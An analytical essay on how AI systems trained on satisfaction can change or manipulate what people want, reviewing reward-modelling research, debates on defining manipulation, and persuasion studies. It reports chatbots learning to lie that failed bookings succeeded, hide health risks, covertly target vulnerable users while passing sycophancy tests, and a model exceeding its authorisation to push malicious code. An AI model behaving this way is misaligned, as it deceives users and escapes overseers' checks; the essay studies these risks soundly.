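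More careful raters could catch the wrong answers, but if an AI has changed what someone wants, her high marks are sincere. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice goes back to fast food and is truly content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

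### A model of people who change

Researchers usually represent this kind of training as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions an AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. A policy tells the AI what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Since the reward function never changes, an MDP cannot represent Alice changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which has five parts.

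| Part | What it stands for | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Whether there is a burger on the table |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, each written θ | Worried about her health, or relaxed about it |
| *A* | The actions the AI can take | Suggest a salad, order a burger, soothe her |
| *T* | The probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action | How likely soothing is to relax her |
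| *R*θ | The score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to each step | What worried Alice, or relaxed Alice, thinks of the burger |

A cognitive state includes anything in a person's mind that affects how she scores events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. She can score the same event differently in different cognitive states, so Alice might give the burger −5 when worried and +5 when relaxed. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could come to have. In symbols, no single policy maximises the expected value of Σ *R*θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the total reward over all time steps *t*, for every θ in Θ.

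Writing a single reward function that takes Alice's cognitive state as one more fact about the world doesn't help, because whoever writes it still has to decide which version of Alice should score the burger.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a man called Bob. At each step, say a day, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even on days when he has come to believe them. Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them, even on days when he has stopped believing them, so no policy is best for both.

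Suppose a developer trains the AI to maximise what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, where Bob scores each day by the preferences he has that day. The total is Σ *R*θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₜ is Bob's cognitive state on day *t*. On the first day, natural Bob gives the conspiracy theories −100. From the second day on, he is a conspiracy theorist and gives them +100 each day. Over *H* days the AI therefore earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2).

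| Days (*H*) | AI shows conspiracy theories every day | AI does nothing, and Bob scores that 0 a day | AI does nothing, and Bob scores that 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 2,800 | 0 | 300 |

If doing nothing scores zero, the AI breaks even after two days and does better by influencing Bob once it plans three days ahead. The same is true if Bob mildly enjoys being left alone and scores that at 10 a day.

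Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose someone has two possible cognitive states, and an AI can permanently move her from one to the other. If her long-run average score after the move would be higher than the best average the AI could get without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to move her. Her objections at the time don't remove this incentive, because they count against the AI only temporarily, while the gain is permanent.

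Shortening the AI's planning horizon would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, pleases people at first but later makes them trust the system less. An AI that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Defenders of real-time reward might object that the scores are wrong. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score it at −10,000. But if he may make his score more extreme to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding up their scores makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both Bobs, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare a person's different selves like that.

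### Scoring by what people wanted at the start

The developer could score every step by Bob's preferences on the first day, using Σ *R*θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the AI will show him conspiracy theories forever. If he ever loses interest, it will revive his interest, because his first-day preferences favor that.

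Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year might not help, because the AI will have kept him the way he was, so he will probably give the same answers. Lock-in would be especially bad for someone like Maya, who at 24 has barely begun to find out what she wants.

Scoring an AI by people's initial wishes can also lead it to change who they are. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An AI that follows his initial wishes would get him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

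### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. None works in all of their examples.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's self scores that day | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end scores everything | The AI can ignore every earlier objection, so it influences Bob even if it has only one day |
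| Initial reward | The self at the start scores everything | It locks people in, and can make them miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | The AI can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's self, but the AI must leave people's development exactly as it would have been | The AI can often do little or nothing |
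| Myopic reward | Today's self, with no thought for tomorrow | It chooses clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and satisfying that self may still turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | One objection is enough to stop the AI, so it often does nothing |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning typically count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. When people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, their ratings are closer to final reward, because the answer has already affected them.

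ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, judged from every cognitive state in Θ, it is expected to do at least as well as an AI that does nothing. From these policies, the AI picks one that can't be made better by one state's standards without becoming worse by another's. This protects people well, but Θ includes every state that the AI could bring about. If an AI is powerful enough to turn Maya into someone who hates all plays, the objection of that possible Maya is enough to rule out suggesting one. ParetoUD would therefore probably allow a superintelligence to do less than a weaker system.

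Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would let an AI try to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps how much conflict the AI may cause over time between a person's layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that when the person looks back at the end over everything that happened, her dissatisfaction stays below a set level. Used alone, this limit would have the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist looks back with great satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, so their proposal depends heavily on whether anyone can define manipulation and distortion.

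### Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will give her energy, or leave her on the couch. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at +100 and wishes the AI would nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues point out that her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. But many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. Any formula that uses only the structure and the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot satisfy anyone who holds both views.

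Perhaps the model leaves out too much. Diana presumably chose to use a personal trainer and knows what it is for, while Bob may not know why his feed has changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life. They also suggest letting people score changes to their own preferences, which the model doesn't directly allow. Diana could then say she welcomes such nudges, and Maya could say she objects to anyone secretly arranging her ambitions.

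None of the eight objectives depends on whether the person knew about the influence or had agreed to it. Their failures are good evidence that developers can't define acceptable influence just by choosing whose satisfaction to count, but much weaker evidence against a rule about *how* an AI may influence people. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

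### What chatbots learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to manipulate people for better ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the Llama model towards the replies that these simulated users liked, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

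In one test, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another test, users asked for advice about something harmful they were considering, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

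Williams and colleagues also tried a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their bad habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

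The researchers tried to prevent this, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. When allowed to reason in private before answering, the chatbot nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

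The experiment confirms that training on satisfaction can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. It provides less evidence about whether an AI would gradually change what people want. Most of the chatbot's tricks exploited wishes that users already had. The smoking test comes closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot influenced users first and collected its reward later, but the researchers had built that reward into the simulation and called the set-up unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiment therefore didn't reproduce the kind of influence the AI had on Maya over a year.

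*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later extended the result to competition by training language models to win over simulated audiences. The models gained sales, votes and engagement, but also became more deceptive and spread more disinformation. A company might therefore come to manipulate people just by trying to keep up with its rivals.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in long conversations. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tailoring models to individual users, simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first reply, while real people did so only gently. With real people, sycophancy on one side of the conversation encouraged it on the other. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply. Experiments without real people could therefore miss a feedback loop that matters for someone who talks to an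 AI every evening.

### What if the AI had done nothing?

Some researchers have tried to define acceptable influence directly. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews a proposal by Max Harms, who admitted in 2024 that he didn't know how to separate good counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he suggested penalising an AI for both. The developer would compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and deduct points for any difference. Harms accepted that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

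Byrnes, who wrote the review, objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only people's basic values, not their plans. He would accept an AI telling him that the shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but not one telling him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much he cares about them. In another of his examples, he was driving home, learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour. His values hadn't changed, because he still wanted to get home. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

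The distinction works well for closed roads, but it is harder to apply to someone who is still working out what she values. If the AI tells Maya that junior doctors often work nights, she changes her plans. A good play about a theatre company shows her what that life is like, and nobody could show her this without also making her care more about it.

Rewarding an AI for keeping people as they would have been if it had done nothing could also give it a reason to steer them. Suppose it suggests a film for innocent reasons and the film happens to draw Maya towards the stage. The AI could then regain the lost reward by quietly drawing her back. Harms would allow the harrowing story about pigs if it were needed to counteract some other pressure, which seems to invite this kind of steering. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an AI that she talks to most evenings, since without it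 she might have read more novels or talked to a different AI.

### What would she want after thinking it over?

Byrnes considers a more generous standard, based on what a copy of Maya would conclude given unlimited time and ideal conditions for reflection. The AI's influence counts as counsel if it moves the real Maya towards those conclusions, and as manipulation if it moves her away from them. The AI could then teach her philosophy, tell her about pigs or change her values, as long as the copy would eventually have reached the same views.

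Nobody knows whether such a copy would reach any definite conclusion. Given infinite time to think, she might go mad, or her conclusions might depend on which book she read first. Byrnes also doubts that everyone's reflection would lead to true beliefs, and has no idea how to train an AI towards such an abstract goal. Even if these problems were solved, the standard depends only on where Maya ends up. If a benevolent AI led her into the career her ideal copy would choose, it would count as a good counsellor even if it had hidden its plan from her for a year.

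A commenter on Byrnes's post describes another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, in which the AI acts only if the person's many possible future selves would on the whole approve, including the selves who would result if it acted differently. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The selves who saw it would approve, but the selves who never saw it could learn what it does and would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it. In Maya's case, the selves who became doctors would help judge the films that made other selves actors.

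This is an improvement on asking only the person the AI has produced, because the AI can no longer choose its own judge. But somebody has to decide how much each future self counts. If one unusual experience would make anybody love cats, it is hard to say whether the selves who had it should get half the weight or hardly any. The commenter expected the proposal to fail with very superintelligent systems unless people could eventually hand the judging to an AI they already had good reason to trust.

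### Removing the reason to steer

A developer could try to make sure that an AI gains nothing by changing people, instead of defining bad influence. Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed in 2022, take this approach. A film suggestion can affect Maya's marks by more than one route. She may give the film a high mark because she enjoyed it, but the film may also change what she wants, which then affects her marks for months. The developer traces these routes and trains the AI only on rewards from the permitted ones, so the AI gets credit for suggesting a film she enjoys but not for making her easier to please.

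This matches the earlier distinction between choosing a remark because it is relevant and choosing it for where it will lead. It would remove the incentive that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it doesn't require anyone to say which changes in a person are good.

However, an AI with no reason to change people may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting at random, whose actions might still shift people's preferences a long way. Path-specific objectives are safe only if people's preferences are "stable", meaning roughly that they don't move far unless something is trying to move them. Farquhar and his co-authors used a simulated recommender system to show that preferences may often be unstable. Good films about actors might draw most viewers towards acting, whatever the reason for recommending them.

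An AI trained this way also has no reason to *prevent* bad changes. If its film suggestions were making Maya lonely, it would ignore that effect, as it had learned to. Byrnes's complaint that an indifferent AI explains things badly applies here too. Still, accidental influence is less dangerous than influence aimed at an outcome, because an AI that isn't trying to get Maya into the theatre won't look for a new approach when one fails.

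### Legitimate changes

Most people accept that some ways of changing someone's values are fine and others aren't. Nora Ammann has called telling them apart the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues say it is still open, and most of their objectives are attempts to avoid solving it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests starting with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, it says that people should treat their future opinions as better informed than their present ones. Someone who learns that she will believe tomorrow that it is going to rain should take an umbrella today. The principle has exceptions, because people forget things, get drunk and believe lies. The commenter calls a change legitimate when the principle holds for it. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't think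 that wanting more would mean they had learned something about heroin.

The test gives a plausible answer about Maya. Suppose someone had told her at 24 that she would want to join the company after working backstage for six months. She could have taken that as evidence that the theatre would suit her. She would probably have given the wish much less weight if she had been told that it would come from an AI picking her films, trips and dinners for that purpose. The test relies on her judgment before the change, so the AI can't pass it by making her grateful afterwards. She must also be given an honest description of the process, which makes the test hard for covert influence to pass.

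It is less reliable for changes that people can't appreciate in advance. A young man who dislikes children might not care that he would love his own. An AI could also influence what Maya trusts before anyone asked her. The commenter admits that "legitimate" is only a convenient label so far, and expects a full account of it to be as complicated as human values. The commenter suggests training an AI by having it predict what people would come to think through a slow process they already trust. Byrnes finds the word "legitimate" helpful but doesn't know how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal.

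### Is there anything to define?

Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", or at least none that would help in building safe AI. The phrase comes from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. A True Name is, roughly, a definition so exact that it still holds when a powerful system searches for ways around it. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the remarks that would steer Maya. A human adviser who tried one or two such remarks would almost certainly fail. An AI that considered a thousand each evening would find about ten that passed, and could use the best of them. The booking chatbot did something similar when it stopped lying and started discouraging people from travelling.

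Byrnes thinks the definition is missing because the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistake about free will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People think someone has manipulated Ahmed when they trace Ahmed's action back to another person's will instead of his own.
2. In doing so, they treat a will as a starting point that has no causes behind it.
3. Every will has causes, as a very capable AI will see, so this idea of manipulation won't reliably restrain it.

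The second step is the weakest. People don't need to imagine the will as uncaused to recognise manipulation, though they may often imagine it that way. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In that description, one agent gives another false or partial information, and the other acts on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. The compatibilists discussed earlier would add that a choice can be Maya's own even though it has causes. Byrnes answered that he meant the discussion of free will only as background, and that his case depends on the failure of every alternative he could find.

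One suggestion Byrnes reviews is that an AI will learn to protect itself from manipulation and could then extend the idea to people. He replies that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips protects that goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. It has nothing like Maya's uncertainty about what to want. Abram Demski suggests recognising agents by the fact that observers can predict what they will achieve but not how. But a person brainwashed by an AI into loving paperclips could still pursue them in clever and surprising ways, so she would count as a full agent. Telling an AI to have as little impact as possible doesn't help either, because good advice can change a life as much as manipulation can.

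"Covert influence" may be easier to define than manipulation. Whether Maya knows that an AI is trying to affect her career doesn't depend on her having an uncaused will or on anybody liking the result. An auditor could check this by comparing what the AI's choices aimed at with what it told her. The definition still isn't a True Name, because an AI could satisfy it by mentioning its aim once in a long message when she was half asleep. But it would be exact enough to show that Maya's AI broke the rule.

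### Wentworth's reply

In the comments, Wentworth gave a reason to think that a True Name exists. A general intelligence, he argued, solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by taking over another part and making it work on the same task. If the parts regularly did this, the system would never finish anything complicated, so any working mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth suspected that there is one natural method, which very capable AIs will find and people may already use. He called the argument frustrating because it contains no description of the method.

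Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and needs to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes. A very hot dryer would do it but would shrink the sweater. People don't solve this by ceasing to care how they look. Byrnes thinks that is because the mind isn't really made of separate parts, and the larger goal stays in the background while someone works on the smaller one. Wentworth answered that the drying task would take attention away from the larger goal without deleting it. He thinks people get caught up in a task and forget why they started it all the time.

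That answer somewhat weakens Wentworth's own case. If human minds often fail to keep their parts in order and still work well enough, a mind may not need an exact solution. Maya also doesn't exist to serve the AI's goals, whereas the part of a mind that dries the sweater exists to serve the larger goal, and the person may drop or redirect it without wronging anybody. Even if every capable AI had a perfect rule for dealing with its own parts, it might not apply that rule to her, and the rule might permit things that she has a right to refuse.

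### Letting people judge

Some of Byrnes's commenters think a perfect definition isn't necessary. One suggests telling an AI not to influence people in ways they would consider manipulation, and to ask about borderline cases. For example, an AI that liked pink ponies would have to admit that it planned to keep mentioning how wonderful they are, and the user could tell it to stop. People would decide for themselves what counts as manipulation, and their answers could differ.

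Another commenter objected that this relies on the judgment of a user who is already under the AI's influence. An AI with a strong enough goal, such as getting pink ponies, would look for influence that worked and that its user wouldn't call manipulation, though she might object strongly if she could see the conversation from outside. Byrnes has a similar worry about whole societies. If an AI follows people's standards but also has a strong goal of its own, it may shift those standards a little each year until they permit it to pursue that goal.

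Both objections assume an AI that is already pursuing a particular result. A system with no goal that steering Maya would serve wouldn't search for gaps in the definition, so a rough definition could be enough. A developer might train the AI only on whether each recipe or film was a good answer to what she asked, never on how she feels months later. Reviewers who don't use the AI could then check samples of its conversations against a written standard that they had fixed before its release. They would probably miss a single remark that nudged her towards the theatre, but would have a good chance of noticing that it had recommended forty films about actors.

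## How much do present AI systems change beliefs and choices?

If today's AI systems can barely influence people, a rough rule backed by sample checks may be enough for now. No published experiment has tried to reproduce what Maya's AI did to her, but researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, whether people act on its advice, and whether they notice when it has an aim of its own.

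### Nine minutes of politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran what are probably the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. People who had these conversations ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

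The researchers questioned some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. If the effect faded steadily, it lost about 3% a day, slower than the tenth per chat assumed in the earlier calculation about Maya. But one follow-up can't show whether the fading was steady, and nobody has tested whether the effects of daily chats add up as that calculation assumed.

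The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. When told to rely on information, they moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Yet when the researchers told another model to make things up, it became no more persuasive.

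This is mostly open persuasion, since participants could see that the model was arguing for a position and could argue back. One part of the study is closer to Maya's case, in which the AI picks one town out of a dozen. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each of 12 or 20 possible replies would change the person's opinion, and sent the reply with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of models that anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. Giving the models information about the person's existing views, age or politics added only 0.4 points on average. So in 2025, information about the listener seemed to make an AI only slightly more persuasive, although these models had far less of it than Maya's AI would have after a year of evening conversations.

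More recent models have been more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did, and it raised nearly three times as much real money for charity. The donations are important evidence because giving money takes more commitment than moving a slider on a survey.

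In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reviews two years of its own research, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The review isn't independent confirmation of the two studies just described, because the Institute's researchers worked on both and those studies probably supplied most of the participants.

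People may also resist a machine less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

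Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether true claims are naturally more persuasive than false ones. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others, and it changed average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. Corrections afterwards reversed the rise in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

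That last safeguard probably works because there is little accurate evidence for most conspiracy theories. It would not protect Maya, because there are plenty of true and attractive things to say about both the theatre and medicine.

### Advice that people say they followed

People's views on a political question can shift by nine points without changing how they live. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied personal decisions instead, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. People were no less likely to follow it when the stakes were high, and even among those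 with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

The 75.6% doesn't measure how much the AI changed what people did. In the control group, where the advice was mostly about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed it. Nobody checked what people had actually done. The trial had no group without an AI, so it can't show how many would have done the same thing anyway. If a woman tells GPT-4o that she has been meaning to update her CV, and it tells her to go ahead, she can truthfully report that she followed its advice. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so the AI wasn't only repeating plans they already had.

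Careers had the lowest rate of the three subjects, at 64.8%. Giving the model details about the person again had a small effect, raising the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o felt slightly worse straight afterwards than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. This matters for the argument that a benevolent AI may steer people because it knows what is good for them. GPT-4o's advice was almost always safe by the standards of the professionals the researchers consulted, and a great many people said they followed it, but the trial found no lasting benefit from asking for it.

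In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants came to feel closer to the model and became slightly more willing to take its advice. One group's model had no information about them, and another's remembered their earlier conversations. Both groups ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. A third group's model drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and these people stayed as willing as before to ask friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a model that uses a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person.

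Every group in this study used an AI, so some of the changes may come from taking part in a five-day study about relationships rather than from the AI. If the effect is real, though, it would remove one of Maya's protections, because her father, aunt and friend can compete with the AI only as long as she still asks them what they think.

### Aims that people don't know about

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave an AI a hidden aim. They asked 233 people to consider imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. For each situation, participants rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with a version of GPT-4o. One option was best for the person described, and the other three were harmful in some way. A neutral version tried to help. The researchers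 told a manipulative version that it would earn 100 points for getting the participant to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the best one.

People who talked to the manipulative version switched to a harmful option in just over 60% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral version, they switched in 13% of the emotional cases. The neutral figure for the financial cases is 35.8% in the paper's abstract and 28.3% in its results section, but both are far below the manipulative version's rate. Another version, which also had a list of manipulative techniques from psychology, had about the same effect as the version that had only the aim, so a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to get a similar result.

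More than three-quarters of participants called the manipulative versions helpful. In the financial cases, 13% of those who talked to the simpler version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who talked to the version with the list. In the emotional cases, fewer than 10% of either group mentioned any. More people may have been suspicious, since the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

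These figures probably overstate how much the same AI could change people's real decisions. The choices were hypothetical, the products had no brand names, and nobody followed up with the participants. It is much easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary fitness tracker than about a career she has been considering for years. Still, this AI was much cruder than Maya's. It had one conversation about each choice, talked about that choice directly, and sometimes relied on guilt or made-up information, which people could have noticed.

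The researchers supplied the hidden aim in this experiment, but an AI may also try to persuade people without being instructed to. The AI Security Institute describes a model that was trying to solve a cyber security challenge in the summer of 2026. The model went beyond what its testers had authorised and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### Suggestions while writing

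People can change their opinions without having a conversation about them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held this opinion.

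Later experiments found the same effect on other topics, including the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave some of 2,582 people biased AI suggestions as they wrote. A survey straight after the task found that the attitudes of people who saw the suggestions had moved towards the AI's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions changed attitudes more than reading ordinary text with the same kind of bias did. Attitudes also moved among people who didn't accept a single suggested word.

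Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards helped.

This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' experiment, in which notices greatly weakened a manipulative chatbot's influence. Those notices may have worked better because they were specific and appeared during the conversation, whereas Naaman's team gave a general warning before or after the task. If so, a line in the terms of service about possible bias will protect hardly anyone. Or people may find it harder to resist influence on sentences they think of as their own, in which case even a good notice might not be enough.

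### The Reddit experiment

Unlike the people in all these experiments, the members of Change My View had not agreed to take part in research. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Some of the accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit.

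Members of the forum award a mark to comments that change their view, and the researchers used these marks to measure how often the AI persuaded people. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI's comments earned the mark three to six times as often as human comments did. They told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over.

The moderators complained to the university. They said members came to the forum to talk to other people and hadn't consented to an experiment. They also said the forum's rules required anyone who posted AI-written text to disclose it. They thought the researchers could have studied the question without using unwitting people, and they objected strongly to the invented identities. The researchers replied that a person had checked each comment before it was posted, that the subject was important, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic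 test impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

One advantage of the experiment as evidence of AI's persuasive power is that nobody was paid to pay attention. But Change My View attracts people who are unusually willing to reconsider, and the marks record only how they felt at the time.

The case is more useful as evidence of what people object to. These members had publicly asked strangers to change their minds, and those who awarded a mark presumably thought they had read a good argument. Many were still angry when they found out. Evidently, their invitation didn't cover persuasion by a hidden machine that might have studied their old posts. We can't tell from the case whether secrecy alone would have upset them as much, because a false claim to be a rape victim is a serious lie whoever tells it. Maya's AI told no such lies, but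 she might make the members' other complaint, that she had agreed to one kind of conversation and somebody was using it for another.

### Ordinary conversations

Many people already ask AI for advice. The title of MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* gives one measure. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them about personal matters. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI daily.

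In early 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships or how to live. Some users asked Claude to judge whether a partner had behaved badly, or had it write entire personal messages, which they apparently sent unchanged. Users tended to rate conversations of this kind more highly than others.

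Even a rate well below one in a thousand would affect many people when hundreds of millions use such systems. But most of these users, unlike Maya, had knowingly chosen to hand over a decision, and people are entitled to ask a friend or an AI what they should do. The analysis also covered only the conversations themselves, so it measured the potential for harm and not how often harm occurred. The high ratings are worrying mainly because training on them could lead a model to take over more decisions than people would want on reflection.

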